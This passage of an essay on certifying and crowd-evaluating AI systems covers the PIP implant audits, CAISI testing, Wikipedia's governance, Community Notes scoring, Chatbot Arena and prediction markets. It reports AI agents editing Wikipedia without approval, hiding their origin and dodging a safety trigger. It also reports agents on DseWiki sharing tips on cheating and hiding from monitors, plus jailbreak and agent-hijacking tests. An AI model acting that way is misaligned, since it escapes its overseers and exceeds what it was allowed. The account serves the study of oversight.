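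The implants carried the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP hired and paid. TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system and design documents, and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. In that period it never had an implant tested or looked at PIP's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before inspections. A French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

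PIP deceived its certifier, so the failure can't be blamed only on a lax auditor pleasing a client. But the certifier relied on documents and scheduled visits, which made the fraud easy to hide. An auditor who reads an AI company's records of bias tests, without running any, can be deceived in the same way.

The courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should pay. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued it for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also said that their work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because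 nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

The same German court was more favourable to such claims in 2020, when it held in another PIP case that a notified body can owe damages to patients if it culpably neglects its duties. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 and liable to some of the women who had sued. Victims of the same implants, approved by the same certifier, could get different results depending on where and when they sued. This uncertainty makes the threat of liability a weaker reason for certifiers to check more carefully.

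After the scandal, the EU passed a law in 2017 that requires notified bodies to visit each medical device manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act gives notified bodies wider access to evidence than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP, but its audit procedure doesn't explicitly require surprise visits. For AI, the equivalent of testing an implant taken off the shelf would be testing the live service without notice.

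Germany's certifiers now also want to help evaluate the most capable models. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper from their association, TÜV-Verband, and its AI laboratory, calls for independent testing and a binding international safety framework. The certifiers would earn money from such testing, but the paper acknowledges that public and private testers need to build the necessary skills.

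### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

A standards agency can also test AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, was doing so long before frontier models existed. In 2019 it published results for 189 face recognition algorithms, which 99 developers had submitted and NIST had run on its own collection of images. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, frequently by a factor of 10 to 100. NIST could measure these errors precisely because each pair of photographs had a known correct answer: either they showed the same person or they didn't. Evaluators have no such answers to check against when they test whether a model would help with a cyberattack or deceive its developer.

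The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither administration's announcement gave it the power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Its early funding was also small, with Congress setting aside no more than $10 million for it in 2024.

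The agreements have produced useful findings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents could take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A process auditor who read only OpenAI's records would very likely have missed them.

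CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test models that anyone can download. The same month, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

The results may well be accurate, but CAISI's position makes it hard for it to judge American and Chinese companies impartially. It belongs to a department that promotes American business, and its 2025 instructions include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its verdicts on foreign models would be more convincing if it also publicly compared American models with one another, and did so just as bluntly. The draft Great American AI Act would also put CAISI in charge of designating most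 private verifiers, so CAISI's priorities would affect who evaluates frontier models as well as what it tests itself.

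## Volunteer communities on the Wikipedia model

CAISI's priorities can change with each administration, but no minister or chief executive sets priorities for Wikipedia's volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in California, runs the servers, while volunteers write the articles, make most of the rules and decide who has broken them. According to *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles in about 300 languages. Because of this scale, it provides far more evidence than any other project on how a decentralised community judges claims. A committee of volunteers also judges software, approving the bots that edit the English edition.

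### How editors settle a disputed claim

In 2026, editors of English Wikipedia disagreed about whether the Bollywood film *Dhurandhar: The Revenge* was propaganda for Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist movement, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Wikipedia has a standard process for such disputes, and most end in its early stages.

Anyone can add the word "propaganda" to an article about a film without asking, but the word has to meet the site's content rules. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) summarises these rules as requiring articles to be objective, to rely on reliable and verifiable outside sources, and to contain no original research. An editor who has watched the film and considers it propaganda therefore can't say so in the article unless critics or scholars have published that view. Editors need to agree on what reliable sources have said about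 the film and how much weight each view deserves, but not on whether the film is propaganda. If most serious reviewers used the word, the article can probably use it too. If three out of forty did, the article might attribute the word to those three or leave it out.

An editor who disagrees can undo the change in seconds, and both versions stay in the page's public history. The two sides should then argue on the article's discussion page until they reach a consensus. Arguments based on the rules count for more than the number of editors on each side. Anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block.

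If that fails, either side can open a request for comment, which invites editors from the rest of the site and often runs for 30 days. An experienced editor who took no part reads the arguments and writes up the outcome. Other editors can challenge the write-up, or reopen the question when new sources appear. Evans and colleagues wanted truth-judging bodies to avoid relying heavily on precedent, and Wikipedia relies on it less than most courts do.

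Administrators, chosen by other editors, can lock the page and block people who misbehave, but their opinion of the film counts no more than anyone else's. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, 15 volunteers elected by the editors, which rules on conduct, not content. It could ban someone for harassing opponents or restrict who edits articles on Indian politics, but it would not decide whether the film is propaganda.

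No single person judges content, so a group with a stake in it has nobody to bribe or replace. But stubborn editors with plenty of free time have an advantage. Articles also repeat their sources' errors because of the sourcing rule. If the newspapers are wrong, an editor who knows better has to wait until a reliable source publishes the correction.

### The Bot Approvals Group

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit without a person approving each change, for example to archive old discussions or remove vandalism. A faulty bot can damage many pages before anyone notices, so the 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers with programming experience, gives that approval.

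Suppose an editor has written a bot that archives old discussions for a group interested in railways. She posts a request that states what the bot will do, how fast it will work and where other editors agreed that they wanted it. Anyone can comment, even without an account. A member of the committee then normally authorises a short trial, in which the bot makes real edits slowly enough for people to review them. The operator has to check the edits and repair any damage. The committee can extend the trial if problems appear, and it approves the task only once the bot works and the community has shown that it wants the work done.

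Small fixes to the program don't need a new request, but a completely new task usually does. If the bot goes wrong, other editors can contact its operator or use its stop button, if it has one, and an administrator can block it. Any editor can ask for a re-examination, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. Approvals expire if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

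Wikipedia's process for approving bots is one of the most open schemes for certifying software before use, but it involves little examination of the software itself. Operators don't have to publish their code, and only those whose bots have administrators' powers must show it to reviewers who ask. The committee can work this way because the bot operates only on Wikipedia, where every edit is public, carries the bot's name and can be reversed. If the operator swapped in a different program, its edits would probably reveal the change. Outsiders can't monitor a chatbot in the same way, because its conversations are private, and nobody can undo advice that a user has already followed.

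Under the policy, the community also decides how many mistakes it will tolerate from bots. Unsupervised bots normally may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because they sometimes "correct" a word that was right. Editors make an exception for removing vandalism, where they can agree on an acceptable rate of false alarms. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to set similar limits for AI.

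The committee used to be more open. In May 2007 an editor proposed abolishing it as a "massive bureaucracy", according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, the volunteers' newspaper. The committee survived and experimented with admitting anyone who had relevant experience. It ended the experiment in February 2008, after a self-nominated member rushed through approval for a bot that broke the policy. Candidates now go through a seven-day public discussion first.

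### Rules on AI-written text and AI agents

Wikipedia's rules for bots don't cover a person who pastes a chatbot's writing into an article, so editors needed separate rules for AI-written text. On November 24, 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder, as Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

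Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 on March 20, 2026, to replace their guideline on writing articles with large language models. The new version prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to polish their own writing, if they review its suggestions and it adds no content, and to translate articles from other editions, under separate rules. Within a week editors had narrowed the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The German edition had already passed a broader ban with almost two-thirds of the vote, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

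Editors can't easily prove who or what wrote a paragraph. The guideline warns that some people write like a language model and requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. It tells editors to check whether the text follows the content rules, which they can do without knowing its author.

Experience in Wikipedia courses supports this approach. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education describes how it looked for AI text in the work of the new contributors it trains. Detection software flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles created since 2022, or about 6%, according to hapticpaper's summary of the same title (2026). Invented sources were fairly rare. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real source that didn't support it, which a reviewer can discover only by reading the source.

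AI agents exposed a gap in the bot rules. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began creating articles related to AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged the account on March 6. The account replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, which stopped the agent from responding, and another blocked the account.

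Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. When an editor later asked about the agent's purpose, it answered at length and named its supposed operator. The string of characters no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then accused the editor of harassment, citing Wikipedia's conduct rules, and lost access to its discussion page as well. Gizmodo reported that the agent acknowledged on its blog that it had not applied for approval.

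The bot rules were written for fast, high-volume programs, but this agent edited at a human pace. Editors caught it largely because it wrote like a chatbot and admitted what it was when challenged. On March 19 they reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and hidden its origin by using home internet connections.

Later that year the Wikimedia Foundation searched its wikis for activity by OpenAI agents. On October 5 it announced that it had found unapproved edits, some of which were apparently attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Almost all the edits were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation also found millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It searched only after reports of similar activity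 on other sites, so volunteer patrols don't seem to have recognised what was happening.

### Accuracy, speed of correction and bias

In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, in 2005, the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also counted 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. Britannica disputed the method. The result suggests that volunteers could come close to paid experts on established science, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy on recent subjects, such as a newly released film.

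AI can now find errors that years of human reading missed. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT to find a mistake in the article featured on the front page each day for 31 days in October and November 2025. In 28 of the articles it found what he alone judged to be a valid error, and he corrected 35 errors in all. Featured articles have passed Wikipedia's most demanding review, but they are long, so one error in each is consistent with a high standard. Semnani and colleagues (2025), at Stanford, used a language model to look for contradictions and estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with another fact there. The Signpost (2025) put the number of inconsistent facts at 80 million or more.

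Editors correct obvious errors faster than subtle ones. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) inserted plausible falsehoods into articles and found that editors removed between a third and a half within 48 hours. Crude vandalism often disappears within minutes, much of it removed by bots. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) studied four periods in 2011 when the main anti-vandalism bot was down. Editors still removed the vandalism eventually, but took almost twice as long. The Bot Approvals Group therefore oversees a large part of Wikipedia's quality control.

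Some falsehoods last much longer. In 2005 a Wikipedia article falsely linked the American journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. Few people were reading the article, and volunteers correct an error only when one of them reads it and knows enough to doubt it.

The volunteers are also unrepresentative. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) corrected a 2008 survey for differences in who had answered it and estimated that 16% of editors worldwide were women. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) reported that women were the subjects of fewer than 19% of English Wikipedia's 1.5 million biographies, and that editors were more likely to propose deleting a woman's biography even when she met the criteria for having one. History and the published sources explain part of the gap in coverage, but not the proposed deletions.

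More editing can reduce political bias in Wikipedia articles. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on US politics by counting phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference shrank as its articles went through more revisions. The quality of a volunteer community's AI evaluations would probably also depend on how much work each system received, so popular chatbots would be scrutinised well and a benefits system used in one county very little.

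### Manipulation and unpaid work

Evans and colleagues suggested that a group with a stake in the outcome would find it hard to control contributors it can't easily locate. This is more true of large communities than small ones. A report that the Wikimedia Foundation published in 2021 found that a group of administrators had dominated Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade, promoting far-right nationalist views and blocking editors who objected. *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a committee that enforces conduct rules across all the editions declared a "systemic failure" at Uzbek Wikipedia. In both cases the remedy had to come at least partly from outside the captured community. A volunteer body with a few dozen active AI testers would be closer in size to these editions than to English Wikipedia.

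People with money have tried subtler ways to influence Wikipedia. In 2015 English Wikipedia blocked 381 linked accounts that had written promotional articles and in some cases demanded payment to protect them. In December 2025 The Signpost reported on emails in which the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's circle planned edits and discussed their progress. An AI developer would have at least as much reason to influence a page that ranks its models, and could have its AI agents edit the page under thousands of names.

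Machine-made text also adds to the volunteers' workload. Bri and colleagues reported that by October 2025 the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days. At that rate, the number would grow about 12.5-fold in a year. Some of the growth may come from editors looking harder, since the count includes only accounts that somebody caught. But by March 2026 administrators were dealing with more and more reports about AI text, and "editors were being overwhelmed", according to a quotation in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

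The basic problem is that checking an AI-written article takes longer than generating it. A chatbot can write an article with 20 citations in under a minute. If a volunteer spends five minutes on each source, checking them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which contributors put in enough effort that others need not clean up after them. AI lets people break that contract with almost no effort.

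The supply of volunteers may shrink at the same time. Chatbots answer questions using Wikipedia's content, so fewer people visit the site, where they might become editors. InternetUA reported in June 2026 that human traffic had fallen by 8% (*Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*). Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, called the fall significant but not catastrophic. He told AFP that AI could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but he would not let it edit directly (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Bayer's experiment points to the same division of labour, in which software looks for errors and a person decides whether they are real.

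### Volunteers who test AI models

Volunteers uncovered one of the larger AI incidents of 2026. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used the wiki for about two months to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a way around the deletions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that other volunteers kept discovering new sites after the findings became public in September.

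The researchers did not need OpenAI's permission because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. PolitiFact (2025) pointed out that readers of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok, could suggest changes but could not see what had been edited. If developers published records of their models' known failures and fixes, volunteers could do much more of this work.

Volunteers also write tests. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022) presents 204 tasks for language models, ranging from chess to social bias, assembled by 450 contributors from 132 institutions. Contributors submitted tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, where others reviewed them in public, and became co-authors if their tasks were accepted. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer research group, maintains free software that runs the same tests on different models, so outsiders can reproduce published scores.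 At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people spent short sessions trying to make eight companies' models misbehave, producing more than 17,000 conversations. Other projects, which select user notes by algorithm or rank models by popular vote, involve much less discussion.

A published test becomes less informative once the models it is meant to examine have learned from it. Wikipedia doesn't have this problem, since its articles improve when more people read them. When OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data in 2023, it found parts of the 204-task collection there and left that test out of its results. The contributors had marked their files with a special string so that developers could filter them out, but nobody could force developers to do so. Keeping some questions secret solves the problem, but it also prevents the open review that catches bad questions.

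Open communities also need to give reviewers enough time to check contributions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for prizes and co-authorship. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, later estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers arrived at a lower figure. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes, so models were scored against some wrong answers.

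A community would also have to drop Wikipedia's ban on original research, one of its central rules. When someone catches a chatbot giving a dangerous false answer, there may never be a news report to cite. The natural substitute is to ask others to reproduce the failure, but that is harder than looking up a citation. Suppose a model gives the dangerous answer in 1% of attempts. A volunteer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss a true report. As with a certifier's tests, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

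Volunteers could share those attempts if they recorded the exact wording, model version and settings, and if the developer left the model unchanged until they finished. A complaint based on a user's private conversation would be harder still to check, because publishing the evidence might expose the user.

Wikipedia trusts some volunteers with private information. Under a change planned for November 2025, only administrators and editors with a special permission could see the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in. A developer could similarly give a few vetted volunteers access to an unreleased model. But the developer would want confidentiality agreements and a way to punish leaks, and the other volunteers could not check the evidence. Such a group would work much like METR, except that its members would be unpaid.

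## Crowd ratings and markets as evaluators

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by arguing until they reach a consensus. Other decentralised bodies instead have thousands of people rate, vote or bet, and use a formula to turn their choices into a verdict. Each contribution takes seconds, and outsiders can check the calculation if the operator publishes its data. The formula's design matters because it determines whose support counts.

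### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to misleading posts. A contributor writes a short note, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the note scores high enough, everyone on X sees it under the post. Meta has since adopted the same algorithm.

Under a simple majority vote, the political side with more raters would choose the notes. X's algorithm, introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

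predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, and i_u is higher for raters who are generous to every note. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm finds the values that best fit the whole record of ratings. The resulting scale usually matches political orientation, although the algorithm does not take anyone's politics as an input.

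*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. The horizontal axis shows each rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis shows their rating, adjusted for their generosity and the overall mean. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n. A note that both sides like produces a high, flat line. If only one side likes it, the line is steep, and more votes from that side do little to raise i_n.

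Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and everyone's viewpoint is either −0.8 or +0.8. Two notes receive 20 ratings each.

| | One-sided note | Cross-party note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −0.8 | 18, all "helpful" | 10, of whom 8 say "helpful" |
| Raters at +0.8 | 2, both "not helpful" | 10, of whom 8 say "helpful" |
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor f_n | About −0.6 | 0 |
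| Note term before shrinkage | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Note term after shrinkage | About 0.2 | 0.41 |

The one-sided note's average rating falls from 1 on one side to 0 on the other, so the line between them passes through 0.5 in the middle. Subtracting the mean of 0.2 leaves 0.3. The other note averages 0.8 on both sides, so the same subtraction leaves 0.6.

The algorithm then shrinks both terms towards zero because 20 ratings are not much evidence. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the effect is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If r is the average rating left after removing the other terms, and k is the number of ratings:

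i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

The cross-party note has a note term of 0.6 × 20 / 28.97, or 0.41. As of November 2026, X's main scoring model requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5. X also applies other checks, such as a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. The note with 80% approval can therefore appear, but the one with 90% approval can't. With only ten ratings in the same proportions, the cross-party note would score 0.32, too low for the main model to approve it yet. Since November 2025, X has also used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

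### Accuracy, delay and reach

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate and to reduce sharing of the posts they appear on. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme, cite three findings in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Allen and colleagues (2024) found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another team estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

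But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no such benefit in a comparison of misleading posts across the platform before and after X expanded the feature. The results are compatible, because a note can't prevent sharing that has already happened. According to Laprevotte, notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, and earlier studies found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happened before its note became visible.

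Some of that delay comes from waiting for someone to write a note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that health-related posts waited a median of 10.4 hours for their first note, which then took another 7.2 hours to get a verdict. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours from writing to approval but an average of 21.7 hours, so a minority of very slow notes greatly raises the average. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. Laprevotte notes that during the 2022 US midterm elections, their median check came four days after a false story first appeared.

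Most Community Notes never receive a final rating. Of the 1.85 million written by January 2025, X had rated 7.9% helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, while 88.1% still needed more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one approved. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024.

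Many of the undecided notes are bad, but many others simply have too few raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

A note can also lose its approval, because X keeps updating its score for two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes attracted many more raters once they were public. Those who usually agreed with a note's writer tended to support it, while those who usually disagreed tended to vote it down. Notes about health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

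Community Notes therefore makes few known errors in what it publishes, but it leaves most cases undecided. That is tolerable for an optional label on a post, but an adjudicator that left nine in ten complaints about AI systems unanswered would be of little use to the people who complained.

### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one, and human contributors still rate every note. A new AI writer has to pass automated checks on 50 notes, including whether at least 95% contain working links. Its daily limit then depends on a score, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

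AI soon wrote most of the displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's own writer, which uses versions of the Grok model, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted all AI writers in the first three weeks of May and found that eight of them had written 50.3% of visible notes. The number of notes displayed each day grew by 86% in the programme's first year with AI. People still cover subjects that the software misses, as 30% of posts with an approved note had no AI proposal.

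*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of human ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). X's writer eases the shortage of ratings a little by withdrawing notes whose early ratings are poor, and it used only 22% of all ratings in June.

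X trained one of the models behind its note writer on what raters had previously found helpful. This should improve the notes, but it also rewards whatever wins approval. Raters who don't open the link won't notice if the source fails to support the note, and may reward a confident tone. Developers who train a system to pass a certifier's tests create the same problem. The scoring formula gives X's writer no special treatment, but X now both runs the system and writes most of the published notes.

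### Public arenas for AI models

The best-known crowd evaluation of AI models is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. A user types a request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names.

The arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model has a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B is:

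P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-scoring model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that voters never compared directly can still be ranked through opponents they have in common.

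A single score hides differences between tasks. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of comparisons on coding requests but only 40% on other requests. If 30% of requests are about coding, A wins 49% overall and ranks below B. If half are about coding, A wins 55% and ranks above it. The ranking can therefore change when different people submit requests, even if the models stay the same.

Scores are also noisy. For closely matched models, a 10-point difference in score corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points in win rate. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 50/√n percentage points for n votes, so it takes about 1,200 votes to reduce the standard error to the equivalent of 10 score points.

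Developers can exploit this noise, even without meaning to. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,300, and releases the one that scores highest. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner scores about 1,315 on average, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 27 variants, the gain is about 20 points. A rival that enters only one equally good model gets no such gain. Users would barely notice a 15-point lead, which implies a 52% win rate, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

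*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had been testing privately in this way and could withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Even limited extra data of this kind could improve a model's results on a related test by up to 112%, which suggests that companies can train for the arena's voters without making a better model overall. Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the arena.

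The arena's operator replied that every developer could submit models for private testing, and that it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. It disputed several of the paper's figures and said that it published scores only for models that developers had released. Open access addresses the charge of favouritism, but not the statistical objection that repeated attempts inflate the best score, whoever makes them. New votes can reduce or remove this bonus. If the operator discarded the private votes and scored the released model only on new ones, the expected bonus would fall to zero. Even if it kept 1,200 private votes, adding 10,800 public ones would reduce a 15-point bonus to 1.5 points.

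Fresh votes don't help people judge a model if the version in the arena differs from the one they can get. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, took second place. The version Meta had released for download was ranked later and came 32nd. Certifiers also struggle to confirm that a deployed system matches the one they examined.

The arena is now a business that sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks, so it has a stake in their goodwill. Its founders formed a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and shortened its name to Arena. A developer would struggle to put pressure on thousands of anonymous voters, but the company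 controls which models appear, how often they are compared and which votes count.

### Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance should buy below 70 cents and sell above it. Evans and colleagues suggest a central, subsidised market that both AI systems and their evaluators could treat as a trusted source. Evaluators would continually turn disputed statements into precise questions for traders. If the price later moved, they would recheck the earlier verdict.

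The subsidy is necessary because few people would otherwise trade on whether a chatbot described a hat correctly. A common way to provide it is an automated trader, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, that always offers a price and raises it as people buy. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, where b is an amount the sponsor chooses, so a b of $1,000 limits the loss to $693. A larger b attracts more informed traders and makes the price harder to move. With b at $1,000, moving the price from 50% to 90% costs b × ln 5, or about $1,609, and the trader loses all of it if the answer is no.

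Markets have predicted the results of expensive checks fairly well. Dreber and colleagues (2015) had researchers trade on whether published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of 41 findings, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants. That accuracy is high enough to help decide what to check first, but too low for a verdict that carries a fine.

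In a tiered review of complaints about AI, traders could replace software. The adjudicator would open trading on every disputed statement, fully investigate a few chosen at random, and cancel the bets on the rest. Since traders wouldn't know which statements would be investigated, they would have to bet carefully on all of them.

### Who settles a market

Somebody still has to declare what happened before a market can pay out. On Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, the company settles each contract under rules it publishes in advance. Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, has relied mainly on a system called UMA. Anyone can propose a result by putting down a deposit, and the result stands if nobody challenges it within a couple of hours. If someone does and the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote on it, and their votes count in proportion to their tokens.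 Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and the others lose a little of their stake.

In early 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, with about $7 million at stake. The market settled as "yes" in late March, although the two countries did not sign a deal until April 30. According to news reports, one large holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

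The wording was part of the problem, since reports in February had said that Ukraine accepted the terms, and "agree" need not mean "sign". But the voting system made the dispute worse, because token holders can bet on a market and then vote on how it is settled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tokens taking part in a vote are worth $40 million. Half of them cost $20 million, but the buyer can resell them after the vote. If the scandal cuts their price by 30%, the buyer loses $6 million, so rigging the vote is profitable if the buyer gains more than that from the result, and the release of a frontier model could be worth far more.

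Kleros, another arbitration system, makes this harder by drawing a small jury at random from people who have staked its tokens. A dissatisfied party can appeal to a larger jury. But jurors earn money by voting with the majority. This reward encourages honesty when the facts are obvious, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. When the facts are obscure, a juror does better by guessing the popular answer than by investigating.

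### Manipulation, expertise and contested questions

To get a bad note approved on X, an attacker needs support from accounts that seem to disagree with one another. Selvam and colleagues, who include X staff, simulated groups of accounts that faked such support. Fewer than ten extra ratings were enough to push as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula, and X also uses other safeguards. It has since added one that asks a random sample of contributors for ratings and blocks a note if their ratings differ too much from the overall result.

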